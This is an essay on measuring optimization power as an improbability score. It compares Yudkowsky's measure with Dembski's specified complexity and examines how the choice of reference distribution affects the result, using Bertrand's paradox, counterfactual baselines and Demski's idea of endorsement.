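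A very high score can also mean that the reference distribution was slightly wrong. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time because of a manufacturing flaw will typically give about 510,000 heads in a million flips. That result scores about 294 bits if the reference distribution is a fair coin and outcomes are ranked by the number of heads. It is overwhelming evidence that the coin is not fair, but no evidence that an optimizer was aiming for heads.

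### When nobody knows the goal

The discussion so far has assumed a known preference ordering, but an observer who meets an unfamiliar system usually has to infer its goal, and some goal will always fit what the system does. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. In a comment under *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, people might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences, though he found it interesting that this causes little trouble in practice.

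Yudkowsky's answer borrows from *minimum message length*, a version of Occam's razor that prefers whichever hypothesis gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Telling someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is should save them more bits in describing their observations than the message about the mind takes up. Otherwise, treating the system as an optimizer has no predictive benefit.

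Writing out any string of 30 coin flips in full takes 30 bits. One can also describe the string by naming a goal, stating how far the string met it, and then picking out the string from the target. Picking it out takes fewer bits than writing it in full, and the difference is exactly the score. The net saving is therefore the score minus the bits needed to state the goal and the level reached.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to state the goal "as many heads as possible" and 5 to give the number of heads. Describing 30 heads in a row by this goal then saves 15 bits. A string of 30 flips with 20 heads scores only 4.3 bits, so describing it by this goal makes the message 10.7 bits longer. For the random-looking string, the only goal that yields a score of 30 bits is to produce that exact string. Stating that goal takes about 30 bits, which leaves no savings to offset the bits needed to claim that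 a mind exists.

This also limits Hanson's worry that some preference explains any behaviour, because a preference that is short to state rarely gives a random outcome a high score. There are at most 2^k preferences with a description of k bits. For each of them, a random draw scores b bits or more with probability at most 2^−b, so the chance that it scores that high on at least one of them is at most 2^(k−b). With 10-bit preferences and a score of 30 bits, that is about one in a million.

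A goal that stays the same has to be stated only once. In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that most things people find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that outlast the period of observation, and that things of one kind, such as humans, often want similar things. If the goal takes 20 bits to state and each solved puzzle saves 3, stating the goal makes the whole message shorter once seven puzzles are solved. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he describes this as spending some of the evidence on inferring the goal and some on inferring the optimizer's power, with successful predictions as revenue.

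Familiar goals can be stated briefly because people already have words for them. Another commenter under *Optimization* warned that people have elaborate ideas of what an intelligent being should prefer, modelled on their own preferences, and would need to justify applying those ideas to aliens or machines. Yudkowsky's example of alien machinery in space avoids part of this problem. An explorer finds cables carrying large currents and discovers that they are flexible high-temperature superconductors. She can recognize an excellent solution to the problem of moving electricity without knowing what the aliens use the electricity for. Many different final goals would lead to the intermediate goal of moving electricity.

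Besides compression, Yudkowsky requires that there be no better description that avoids mentioning optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it "wants" to come up heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. Describing a system by its goals is useful when an observer can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there, especially if she keeps disturbing it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being mechanically, without mentioning what the human wants. The test therefore shows whether a description in terms of goals is useful, which is a weaker conclusion than that there was an optimizer in the system's history.

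### Specified complexity

One reader of the 2008 post joked that it gave intelligent design a new argument, that a universe highly optimized for life must have an optimizing agent behind it. Dembski had by then spent a decade developing a similar inference. He argues that an event points to an intelligent agent if it is both very improbable and "specified", meaning that it matches a suitable independent pattern.

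His favourite example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who drew lots for the top line of the ballot, which gives a party an advantage. Democrats came first in 40 of 41 draws. If the draws were fair, the probability of Democrats coming first at least 40 times is 42/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 50 billion. This is the same calculation as the improbability score, with sequences ranked by the number of Democrats, and it gives 35.6 bits.

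To apply the method to nature, he lists the "chance hypotheses" that could explain an event. These include every process without a designer, even fully deterministic ones. If the target is improbable enough under each, he infers design. He uses 10^−150, or about 498 bits, as a safe threshold for any situation. This allows for every event that could have occurred among all the particles in the universe over a billion times its present age.

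The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), which Dembski wrote with Winston Ewert, turns the idea into a single number. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024) notes that this "algorithmic specified complexity" replaces the criterion he had used before. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, defines it as

SC(E) = −log₂ P(E) − K(E)

where P(E) is the probability of the event under a chance hypothesis and K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest description that identifies it. He shows that all the events with a specified complexity of n bits or more have a combined probability of at most 2^−n. This is essentially the argument about short goals given above, extended to descriptions of every length, and the formula has the same form as Yudkowsky's accounting of messages. As a way to stop people from inventing a pattern after the event, the subtraction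 is sound.

The choice of description can decide the result. About 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins of 80 amino acids binds ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy, according to a passage from the second edition quoted in the forum thread *Dembski: Building a Better Definition of Intelligent Design*. That probability corresponds to roughly 36 bits. Dembski and Ewert allow 20 bits for each word of the description, or 40 bits for "binds ATP", so the specified complexity is 36 − 40 = −4 bits, and they infer no design.

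A royal flush in poker is an awkward case for the same formula. Dembski says that a royal flush and a single pair both have short descriptions, but only the flush arouses suspicion of cheating, because it is much rarer. Its probability is 4 in 2,598,960, or 19.3 bits of improbability. At 20 bits a word, "royal flush" has a specified complexity of about −21 bits, well below the protein's. The suspicion is still reasonable, because players know that cheats exist and that a cheat would like a royal flush. The formula omits that knowledge, which belongs in P(O) and P(E | O).

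### Elimination and comparison

Critics object that the design inference leaves out those two terms. In a TalkOrigins critique of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch*, Richard Wein calls the method purely eliminative, because it accepts design once the alternatives have failed and never examines design on its merits. He imagines archaeologists who cannot agree whether a flint from a site of early human habitation is an arrowhead. If they had been told it came from Antarctica, where no flint-using people ever lived, they would be much more inclined to attribute its shape to nature. The chance that natural forces would shape the stone that way is the same in both cases, but a human maker is less plausible in Antarctica.

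Elimination also fails when the list of natural causes is incomplete. Wein points to fairy rings, circles of mushrooms that people attributed to fairies before anyone knew that the fungus spreads outwards at a uniform rate. Kepler thought the Moon's large craters were too round to be accidental and concluded that its inhabitants had made them. In both cases, random scattering was a poor explanation, and the actual cause was a natural process that nobody had listed.

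Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, describe a case in which scientists avoided mistaking a natural signal for a designed one. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses from space that repeated every 1.337 seconds, and her team nicknamed the source LGM-1, for "little green men". They considered both intelligent senders and natural causes. Similar signals then turned up from other directions, and it seemed implausible that several separate civilizations were sending them. The sources were spinning neutron stars. A regular train of pulses is improbable under random timing and has a very short description, but simple physical processes often produce regular output. Elsberry and Shallit suggest that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computations, which need no designer.

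In passages that Wein quotes from *No Free Lunch*, Dembski replies that identifying all the relevant chance hypotheses takes considerable background knowledge, so the inference is not purely eliminative. He says that a sceptic who thinks one is missing must propose it and argue for its relevance. He adds that it makes no sense to demand that every possible chance hypothesis be eliminated, since any event is certain under some probability distribution. In *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, Dembski (2012) also rejects the philosopher Robin Collins's proposal to compare likelihoods, arguing that the comparison would have to presuppose Dembski's own method of detecting design.

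The reply about certainty is correct, and elimination does spare the investigator from guessing what an unknown designer would do. But requiring sceptics to supply the missing hypothesis makes design the default whenever they cannot. Wein accepts that someone can reject a hypothesis without having a better one. He objects to accepting design merely because other hypotheses have been rejected, when the proper answer may be "we don't know".

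### Which alternatives the score rules out

The dispute over biology is about P(E), the probability of the event without a designer. According to Wein, the only biological object to which *No Free Lunch* applies the method is the flagellum, the rotating tail that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to swim. One part of the calculation assumes that 250 proteins are drawn at random from the bacterium's 4,289 kinds, and that 500 kinds would be acceptable at each draw. The probability is (500/4289)²⁵⁰, or about 10^−233, which is well below the threshold. But no biologist proposes that a flagellum appeared in this way. Wein compares the assumption to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Dembski excludes natural selection by a separate argument, which Wein says overlooks that parts can change their function as they evolve.

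Elsberry and Shallit also find that Dembski usually eliminates only one chance hypothesis, with a uniform distribution, although his stated method requires him to eliminate all the relevant ones. Even for Caputo, he considers only a fair coin. They suggest alternatives, not all of them serious, such as a gangster threatening Caputo on every occasion but one, or Caputo picking up a two-headed coin by mistake.

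Dembski (2022), in *Conservation of Information*, denies that his arguments depend on uniform probability. He says that specified complexity, like his theorems about search, tries to use the actual probabilities. *Specified Complexity Made Simple* says more explicitly that demonstrating specified complexity in biology requires finding a system with a short description that is unlikely to evolve "even by Darwinian means". This is the right requirement, and it answers the objection that the definition itself leaves selection out.

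The worked examples do not clearly meet it. For the fold of beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, the same article reports a specified complexity of 215 bits, based on work by the biologist Douglas Axe. Adding back 40 bits for a two-word description gives 255 bits, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, which matches Axe's estimate of how rare working sequences are among all possible ones. If the figure comes from that estimate, it is again a probability under random sampling. Dembski concedes that the probability of the DNA of *E. coli* is far from clear, with or without natural selection.

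The Panda's Thumb's *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) argues that this gap is still open. Dembski and Ewert never connect their measure to fitness, and the distribution they use is unrelated to the probability of evolving. A whale whose genes made it grow to look exactly like a sequoia would have high specified complexity but be very poorly adapted. The review notes that around 2005 Dembski's earlier criterion had become a label to apply to an adaptation after someone had shown by other means that natural selection could not produce it. The current definition could become the same kind of label. Once P(E) has to include selection, nearly all the work is in calculating it, and subtracting the length of a description does not help.

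Yudkowsky's inference avoids this difficulty because its conclusion is weaker. His null hypothesis is that no optimizer was at work, and natural selection is an optimizer. For a rabbit, he therefore needs only q, the chance under random sampling. Its tiny value is good evidence for some optimizer, such as natural selection or an engineer. Dembski must also reject natural selection to reach his conclusion, so he needs the value of p for natural selection.

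To compare a designer with natural selection using the odds form of Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior odds by P(E | designer) / P(E | selection). The probability under random sampling does not appear in that calculation, so raising the rabbit's score from 200 bits to 200 million would not, by itself, favour either explanation.

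## The objection that the reference distribution is arbitrary

A rabbit is improbable under random sampling, but how improbable depends on the sampling procedure. Shaking a box of atoms and stringing DNA bases together by rolling a die are both random, yet they give a rabbit very different scores. Someone has to choose between them, because the formula for the score doesn't specify which to use. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claimed that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem".

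The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. An outcome has no improbability score until someone supplies a reference distribution.
2. Neither the outcome nor the preference ordering supplies one.
3. Different reference distributions give the same outcome different scores.
4. The score therefore does not measure the optimizer alone.

By its formula, the score depends on a reference distribution. It is hard to deny that neither the outcome nor the ordering supplies one, because a ranking from worse to better fits any assignment of probabilities. Dembski wrote that the spaces that optimization algorithms search typically come with a uniform probability. Wein replies in his TalkOrigins critique that such a space is a set of possible solutions, with no distribution attached.

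The conclusion is therefore sound, but it leaves open how much of the score depends on the choice.

### One cube, three scores

Suppose a workshop makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and smaller cubes are better. It produces a cube with a side of 0.1 metres. If every side length is equally likely under random sampling, a random cube is at least this small one time in ten, and the workshop scores 3.3 bits.

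One can equally well describe cubes by their volume, which for this one is 0.001 cubic metres. If every volume between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a random cube has a one in a thousand chance of being this small or smaller, and the score is 10 bits. A third person might assume that every face area is equally likely, which makes the chance one in a hundred and the score 6.6 bits.

A rival workshop that produced the best of 100 equally likely designs for something else would also score 6.6 bits. It would beat the cube workshop by 3.3 bits if side lengths are equally likely, tie with it if face areas are, and lose by 3.3 bits if volumes are.

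More generally, if the side length raised to the power k is uniformly distributed, the cube scores 3.32 × k bits, so we can get any positive score by choosing k. Nobody would have a reason to use the seventh power, but length and volume are both natural choices. We can't tell from the finished cube whether to compare it with a machine that cuts at a random mark on a ruler, which would make all side lengths equally likely, or one that pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould, which would make all volumes equally likely.

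### Bertrand's paradox

The cube is a variant of an old puzzle about the *principle of indifference*. In the economist John Maynard Keynes's formulation, alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a side is at most half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the principle is applied to lengths, areas or volumes, so the same event scores 1, 2 or 3 bits.

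The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one fixes an end of the chord and picks its angle at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. An optimizer that aimed for long chords and just reached this length would score 1.6, 1 or 2 bits respectively. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, translates Bertrand's verdict that none of the three answers is wrong, none is correct, and "the question is badly posed".

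*Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (Shackel, 2007) treats the paradox as a problem for the idea that the principle is enough to assign probabilities rationally. *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference* (Caputo and Buonocore, 2025) notes that interest in the paradox has lasted more than a century.

The problem also arises for discrete quantities, and Norton gives a case with only 13 possibilities. A diamond-shaped board has five rows with 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, and its columns have the same lengths. Someone has chosen one square by an unknown method. If all the rows are equally likely, the top and bottom squares each have probability 1/5, since each is alone in its row. Both lie in the middle column, which must then have a probability of at least 2/5. But there is equally good reason to treat all the columns as equally likely, which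 would give the middle column a probability of only 1/5.

Suppose higher squares are better and an optimizer reaches the top one. It scores 3.7 bits if all 13 squares are equally likely, 2.3 bits if all the rows are equally likely, and 4.6 bits if all the columns are equally likely and so are the squares within each column.

These arguments refute the idea that someone who knows nothing about a process can work out the reference distribution from the list of outcomes. They don't refute Yudkowsky's formula, which works with any reference distribution. In plenty of cases the list does seem to be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where hardly anyone would worry about a redescription that gives a chance other than 1/3. The list is also enough for cards and coins, but this makes them misleading illustrations of the score. Few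 things that engineers or natural selection produce have such an obvious set of equal alternatives.

### What survives every choice

Whatever the reference distribution, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one. If outcome x ranks above outcome y, then anything at least as good as x is also at least as good as y. The target for x therefore lies inside the target for y and can't be more probable than it.

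The two can tie, because a reference distribution may give zero probability to everything from y up to but not including x. Otherwise x scores higher. A cube with a side of 0.1 beats a cube with a side of 0.2 in every row of this table, but the size of its lead varies:

| Equally likely under random sampling | Score for side 0.2 | Score for side 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side lengths | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
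| Face areas | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Volumes | 7.0 | 10.0 | 3 |

The score depends on the choice of reference more than speed does, because changing the reference distribution can also change the difference between two scores. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform disagree about how fast two cars are going, but at everyday speeds they agree on the difference between the cars' speeds.

If the reference distribution is unrestricted, the scores contain no information beyond the ranking. For any list of scores over a finite set of outcomes that starts at zero for the worst outcome and never falls as the outcomes get better, we can choose a reference distribution that produces it. For instance, four outcomes get the scores 0, 1, 2 and 50, from worst to best, if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 − 2^−50 and 2^−50.

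Even when the ordering of outcomes is fixed, changing the reference distribution can reverse a comparison of average scores. With eight equally likely outcomes, as before, a steady optimizer that always reaches the third best scores 1.42 bits, and an erratic one that reaches the best half the time and the worst half the time averages 1.5. If the probability of the best outcome is doubled and those of the second and third are reduced equally to compensate, the steady optimizer still scores 1.42 bits, but the erratic one's average drops to 1. The comparison cannot reverse only if, for every level of the ranking, one optimizer is at least as likely as the other to reach that level or better.

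Comparisons between different orderings, however, can depend on the reference distribution. Norton uses the colours of visible light, with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, to show that treating all wavelengths as equally likely conflicts with treating all frequencies as equally likely. Suppose one lamp maker wants the shortest wavelength possible and gets 500 nanometres, while another wants the longest and gets 600. If wavelengths are equally likely, each result is in the best third of the range for its maker and scores 1.6 bits. If frequencies are equally likely, the first lamp maker scores 1.1 bits and the second 2.2.

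### Which units to shuffle

Choosing a reference distribution for an object with parts often starts with choosing what to shuffle. Yudkowsky's Corolla scored more than 200 bits as an arrangement of atoms, but would score perhaps a dozen bits as one of several thousand arrangements of its air-conditioner parts. TalkOrigins raises the same question about texts and genomes. One could treat a sentence as a random sequence of characters or words, and a genome as a random arrangement of genes, codons (groups of three bases), base pairs or atoms.

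The target phrase of the Weasel program shows how much the choice of reference distribution matters. In each row of the table, only the exact phrase counts as a success.

| What random sampling does | Score of the phrase in bits |
|---|---|
| Shuffles its six words | 9.5 |
| Shuffles its 28 characters, including spaces | 75 |
| Draws 28 characters from 26 letters and a space | 133 |
| Draws 28 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard | 184 |

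The last two rows differ only in the size of the alphabet. Wein asks why Dembski allows for all 26 capital letters, many of which do not occur in the phrase, but not for lower-case letters, digits or Greek letters. Dembski also does not consider strings longer or shorter than the one he observed. He advises including as many possibilities as might plausibly occur in the context. Wein objects that this overestimates the improbability and so favours a false inference to design. The same advice would inflate the improbability score of any optimizer whose target stays the same size while the number of alternatives grows.

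Always using the finest division of the possibilities, though apparently principled, can give the wrong probabilities. Norton considers two coins on display. Someone who counts "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" as equally likely gives two heads a probability of 1/3. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will want to split "one head" into two cases, which lowers the probability to 1/4. But that correction depends on the coins having been tossed independently. If a collector laid them out, she probably wanted to show both sides, in which case one head is nearly certain.

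Many quantities also have no finest division. Any range of wavelengths can be divided into smaller ranges, and so can any range of positions for an atom. Shuffling a car's atoms therefore still requires choosing which positions count as equally likely.

### Infinite and enlarged spaces

Some outcome spaces have no uniform distribution. Suppose the outcomes are the positive whole numbers. If each had the same probability above zero, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the best one can do is a sequence of progressively flatter distributions, none of which is flat. Computer programs of any length form an infinite space like this, as do machines with any number of parts.

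Flatter distributions do not bring the scores closer to a fixed value. Suppose smaller numbers are better and an optimizer reaches 1,000. It scores 10 bits if the numbers up to a million are equally likely and 20 bits if the numbers up to a billion are, and the score keeps growing without limit as the range gets longer. If larger numbers are better, the score falls towards zero, because almost every number in a long enough range is at least 1,000. The same would happen if the optimizer reached a trillion. Some theorists drop the rule of probability that forbids a flat distribution over all the whole numbers, but then every finite target has probability zero and an infinite score.

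A finite space causes a related problem if its boundary is arbitrary. Tim Tyler, who commented on the measure in 2008 and later, argued that enlarging the search space need not make a problem any harder. In one of his examples, the task is to find the smallest prime number between a million and a billion, and then between a million and a trillion. The answer to both is 1,000,003, and anyone who counts up from a million finds it at the third number. But if all whole numbers in the range are equally likely, this answer scores 29.9 bits for the first range and 39.9 for the second.

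Tyler also mentions compressing the human genome, which means looking for the shortest program that produces it. He doubts it matters whether the search covers all programs below 1 gigabyte or all those below 10 gigabytes. But nearly all the programs in the larger space are close to 10 gigabytes long, so under uniform sampling the score of any given solution rises by 72 billion bits, although the solution and everything better than it are unchanged.

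The higher score is correct for someone who draws candidates at random, because she would need about a thousand times as many tries to find the prime in the larger range. But it is wrong for someone who starts with the smallest numbers or the shortest programs, as most people would.

Enlarging the outcome space can even give a high optimization score to someone who does nothing. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list that contains one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and "a zillion" in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the laws to hold then gets a very high score every day without doing anything. The commenter argues that a measure of optimization should take into account what would have happened anyway. The scores are inflated because the added outcomes are given as much probability as the original one. Adding outcomes with zero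 reference probability would leave every score unchanged.

### Processes that settle by themselves

Physical processes that settle into a stable state also look like strong optimizers when the reference distribution is uniform. A marble dropped into a round bowl 20 centimetres across comes to rest within a millimetre of the lowest point. Seen from above, that area is one ten-thousandth of the bowl. If every position is equally likely and lower is better, the marble scores 13.3 bits, twice as much as the workshop that produced the best of 100 designs. A hundred marbles in a hundred bowls score 1,329 bits. If the reference distribution instead describes where marbles come to rest in bowls, they score close to zero.

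TalkOrigins makes the same point on a larger scale. A smooth ellipse is extremely improbable under a uniform distribution over paths around the Sun, and so is a crystal under a uniform distribution over arrangements of its molecules. Yet gravity readily produces the ellipse, and chemical bonding the crystal. The bowl and the Sun's gravity may count as optimizers under the broad definition, so these scores aren't strictly mistakes. But crediting them to an engineer would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what the engineer had contributed.

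Even "uniform" is ambiguous for a physical system. Suppose a box holds a million gas molecules, which all start in the left half and then spread out. States are ranked by how evenly the molecules are divided between the halves, and the target is any state with between 49 and 51 per cent of them in the left half. If every number of molecules on the left is equally likely, the gas scores 5.6 bits for spreading out. If instead each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, an almost even division is practically certain and the score is almost exactly zero.

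The same ambiguity arises in particle physics. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and the best outcome is for both to be in state A. Counting the particles as separate individuals gives four equally likely arrangements, so the best outcome scores 2 bits. Photons follow Bose-Einstein statistics, which counts only how many particles are in each state. This gives three equally likely arrangements and a score of 1.6 bits. Two electrons cannot share a state, so for them the outcome is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each rule results from applying the principle of indifference to a different division of the possibilities, and only experiments could show which particles follow which rule. So the right reference distribution for a physical process can be a matter of fact even where the principle of indifference fails to identify it.

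### Tacos and obvious solutions

The commenter who called the default distribution the entire problem gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. With the same reference distribution for both places, the taco gets the same score in both. One can instead adjust the distribution to the place. Suppose that someone who wanders around for an hour ends up with a taco one time in 16 in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert. A taco then scores 4 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert.

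The commenter raises two objections to the adjustment. Probabilities seem to describe what people know rather than the world itself. And knowing that tacos are less likely in the desert requires already understanding what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. Counting how often tacos turn up requires no theory of difficulty, but the count depends on what the person does by default. It would differ depending on whether the person stood still, wandered about or asked for directions, and asking for directions is already a way of trying to get a taco.

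Yudkowsky described a similar effect in how people judge each other's solutions. If a person finds a solution without noticeable effort, a solution that good seems probable to her, so an equally good one doesn't impress her. It might still be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. He argued that people in 2008 said artificial intelligence had made no progress because they were comparing programs with solutions that any person finds obvious.

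A sorted deck of cards scores 226 bits if the reference distribution is a random shuffle, but close to zero if it is what an ordinary adult does when asked to sort a deck. Yudkowsky says that people who make the second kind of comparison are judging impressiveness, which he regards as more complicated than optimization power because it depends on facts about human minds. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that one cannot test his measure by checking whether it agrees with people's sense of how well something was done, because people implicitly use a different reference distribution.

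### Whether the score describes the world

Some critics think the problem is more basic than the choice of distribution. The commenter who brought up tacos says that length seems to belong to the territory and Yudkowsky's measure to the map, because an object has its length whatever anyone thinks, whereas probabilities describe what someone knows. On this view, a measure of optimization should describe what a system does and should not depend on what anyone knows.

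The commenter compares the difficulty with one in thermodynamics. The physicist E. T. Jaynes treated entropy as a reflection of an observer's uncertainty about the exact arrangement of a system's particles, which seems to imply, implausibly, that ice cubes melt because people become more uncertain about them. A defender of Jaynes can answer that the ice melts whatever anyone knows, and that knowledge affects only the entropy figure. A similar answer works for optimization, since a workshop makes the same cube whichever scale people use to score it. However, physicists arrive at the same entropy figures because they largely agree on which variables to use to describe ice, such as temperature and pressure, and there is no comparable agreement about cubes, cars or tacos.

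Another participant proposed replacing uncertainty with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of water, which the participant considers a fact about the world, not about anyone's knowledge of it. On this proposal, a system is being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, though the participant was still working out the mathematics. One difficulty is that someone can bring a system into a state she prefers while its complexity rises, as when she melts ice to make tea.

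Other participants defended the score with the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have been tidy without the robot with probability 1/2048, and the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. They say these bits measure the difference between the actual world and a world without the robot, not uncertainty about the robot. If the observer learns that the probability is only 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits, so more knowledge can make the robot look stronger.

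A critic replied that worlds without the robot exist only in the mind, because the world goes only one way. The defender answered that an experiment could replace the imaginary world. Someone could prepare the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of a system, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. The objection that the score describes only knowledge applies to the first two. If the reference distribution consists of physical probabilities, the score is as much a fact about the world as those probabilities are. Dependence on knowledge is also harmless when an observer uses the score as evidence that an optimizer was at work, since the strength of evidence depends on her background knowledge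 anyway. It is a bigger problem when the score is meant to record how far an outcome was pushed, because people with different information should be able to agree on that.

Ignorance may be the wrong source of a reference distribution. Critics of the principle of indifference say it extracts information from ignorance, and some say that a person who knows nothing should give a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1. The score could then be anything from zero to infinity. Norton accepts that we should treat possibilities alike when our reasons don't distinguish between them, but he denies that this means giving them equal probabilities. Under complete ignorance, he would assign the same degree of support to every claim that could be either true or false. The claim that an outcome is at least as good as the best one would then have the same support as the claim that it is at least as good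 as the second worst, so the scores would not even preserve the ranking of outcomes.

The commenter who imagined broken laws of physics argues that a counterfactual prior, by which they mean a reference distribution, is unavoidable. Anyone who tries to do without one will end up with something equivalent while pretending that it is objective. This is persuasive, and it also applies to the robot experiment. Somebody has to decide what counts as preparing the same room, including whether a housemate who sometimes tidies up can come home. If she can, and would have tidied the room half the time, the robot's score drops from 11 bits to 1.

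## Proposals for choosing the reference distribution

### What would happen without the optimizer

The most intuitive reference distribution describes what would happen without the optimizer. Matt MacDermott used this rule to assign the tidying robot 11 bits, since the room had a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The rule can also settle the dispute over the workshop's cube if somebody knows which machine the workshop replaced.

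The default distribution can describe the world before the optimizer started or the world without the optimizer. *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 post, allows either reading, but they can give very different scores. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a winter night. The room was already at 20 degrees in the evening, so the thermostat scores zero compared with the state before. If an unheated room would stay that warm only one night in 1,024, the thermostat scores 10 bits compared with the world without it. A rooster that crows for daylight gets a positive score compared with the state before, because it was dark before the rooster crowed and light afterwards. It scores zero compared with the world without it, because the sun would have risen anyway. Comparing with the world without the optimizer gives the sensible answer in both cases.

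It can still be unclear what the world without the robot contains, as with the housemate who sometimes tidies up. Switching the robot off for a day leaves the room untidy, but if the owner had never bought it, she might have bought another brand that tidies the room nine times in ten. Compared with a world containing that other brand, the robot scores only 0.15 bits.

Individual scores also stop summing to the joint score when several optimizers work on the same outcome. If there are two robots in the room and either would tidy it alone, removing one changes nothing, so each scores zero, although removing both gives them a joint score of 11 bits. If the job instead takes both robots, because one has to lift the sofa while the other sweeps under it, removing either one leaves a 1/2048 chance of a tidy room. Each then scores 11 bits, for a total of 22 bits, twice their joint score.

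The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found a more basic difficulty in 2012. If a system exists, any final state of the whole world includes it. The reference distribution contains only states without the system, so strictly speaking the actual outcome is not among them. To calculate a score, someone has to pair each of these states with one that is the same except that the system exists. But most of those partners are impossible, because the system would never have let them happen.

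Armstrong suggests describing states coarsely enough that the descriptions leave out whether the system is present. This is easy for the robot, since "tidy" and "untidy" describe only the floor, not whether a robot is standing on it. It is much harder for a national government if states are ranked by how well its citizens live, because removing the government also removes the courts and the currency, and some of the citizens would have been born elsewhere or not at all.

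*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also allows the reference distribution to be based on what would follow from a default action at a chosen moment, which leaves everything before that moment unchanged. This works well for anything with an off switch, but less well when doing nothing has drastic effects. An airline pilot who lets go of the controls just before touchdown will probably crash, so any pilot who lands gets credit for avoiding a crash, however clumsy the landing. The method is also hard to apply to natural selection, which has no default action.

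Even when people agree on the default, experiments can only confirm small scores. To check the figure of 1/2048, someone would have to leave many thousands of messy rooms alone and count how many became tidy. For scores as large as the wooden wagon's, people have to rely on a model of what would happen without the optimizer.

### An observer's model without the agent's competence

Yudkowsky imagined visiting a distant city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next intersection, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, treats the improbability score as a formal version of this idea. Outcomes could be ranked by how soon the car arrives, and the reference distribution could keep the friend as the driver but remove the friend's competence, so that the friend turns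 at random at every intersection.

If the drive has ten intersections with three ways to go at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices. If only one of them is the fastest route and the friend takes it, the friend scores 15.8 bits.

Demski thinks this can be a useful notion of agency but finds the baseline artificial, because it doesn't match what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky expects the turns to look random to him and the car to arrive on time whichever way it goes. Under those beliefs, a prompt arrival is nearly certain and scores close to zero. To get 15.8 bits, he has to ignore his friend's competence while keeping his other beliefs, such as those about the street layout.

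It is often clear how to selectively forget the agent. Demski doubts that there is a general procedure, because one must first decide what counts as part of the agent. An algorithm for this would probably need an "agency detector". He concludes that the score can be used to check agents someone has already found, but not to find them.

Choosing a reference distribution also means choosing how much competence to remove. The friend who turns at random still stays on the road and stops at red lights. If the steering is random too, the score is far higher. Suppose a car with random steering has a one in two chance of staying on the road each second. A drive of 20 minutes then adds 1,200 bits, and the friend's knowledge of the city makes up a negligible share of the score.

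Altair suggested a baseline that does not depend on an observer's beliefs. It models the whole system as dynamical, with fixed laws leading from each state to the next, and compares the path the system takes with all the paths it could take. This still requires choosing a probability for each path, and with a uniform choice the marble in its bowl would again look like a strong optimizer.

Demski's own remedy is to give up the baseline. In his account, Alice *endorses* Bob's choice, relative to some goal, if she would make the same choice herself after learning what Bob chose. She then regards Bob as optimizing for that goal. In the airport example, Yudkowsky would take whichever turn he learned his friend had taken, because the friend knows the way. He can use his actual beliefs to judge that his friend is optimizing, without having to forget anything.

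Endorsement gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski recovers some idea of degree by comparing agents. If Alice would still follow Carol's choice after hearing Bob's, but would not follow Bob's after hearing Carol's, then she trusts Carol more. This ranks some agents, though he had not checked whether the ranking is transitive, so that trusting Carol more than Bob and Bob more than Dave implies trusting Carol more than Dave. The ranking also depends on what Alice knows.

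### Random programs instead of random outcomes

Under uniform sampling, a larger outcome space gives a higher score even when the task is no harder. Finding the smallest prime above a million is one example. Armstrong gives another, in which an agent that prefers small numbers prints 0. This output scores 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and 66 bits if it is limited to twenty.

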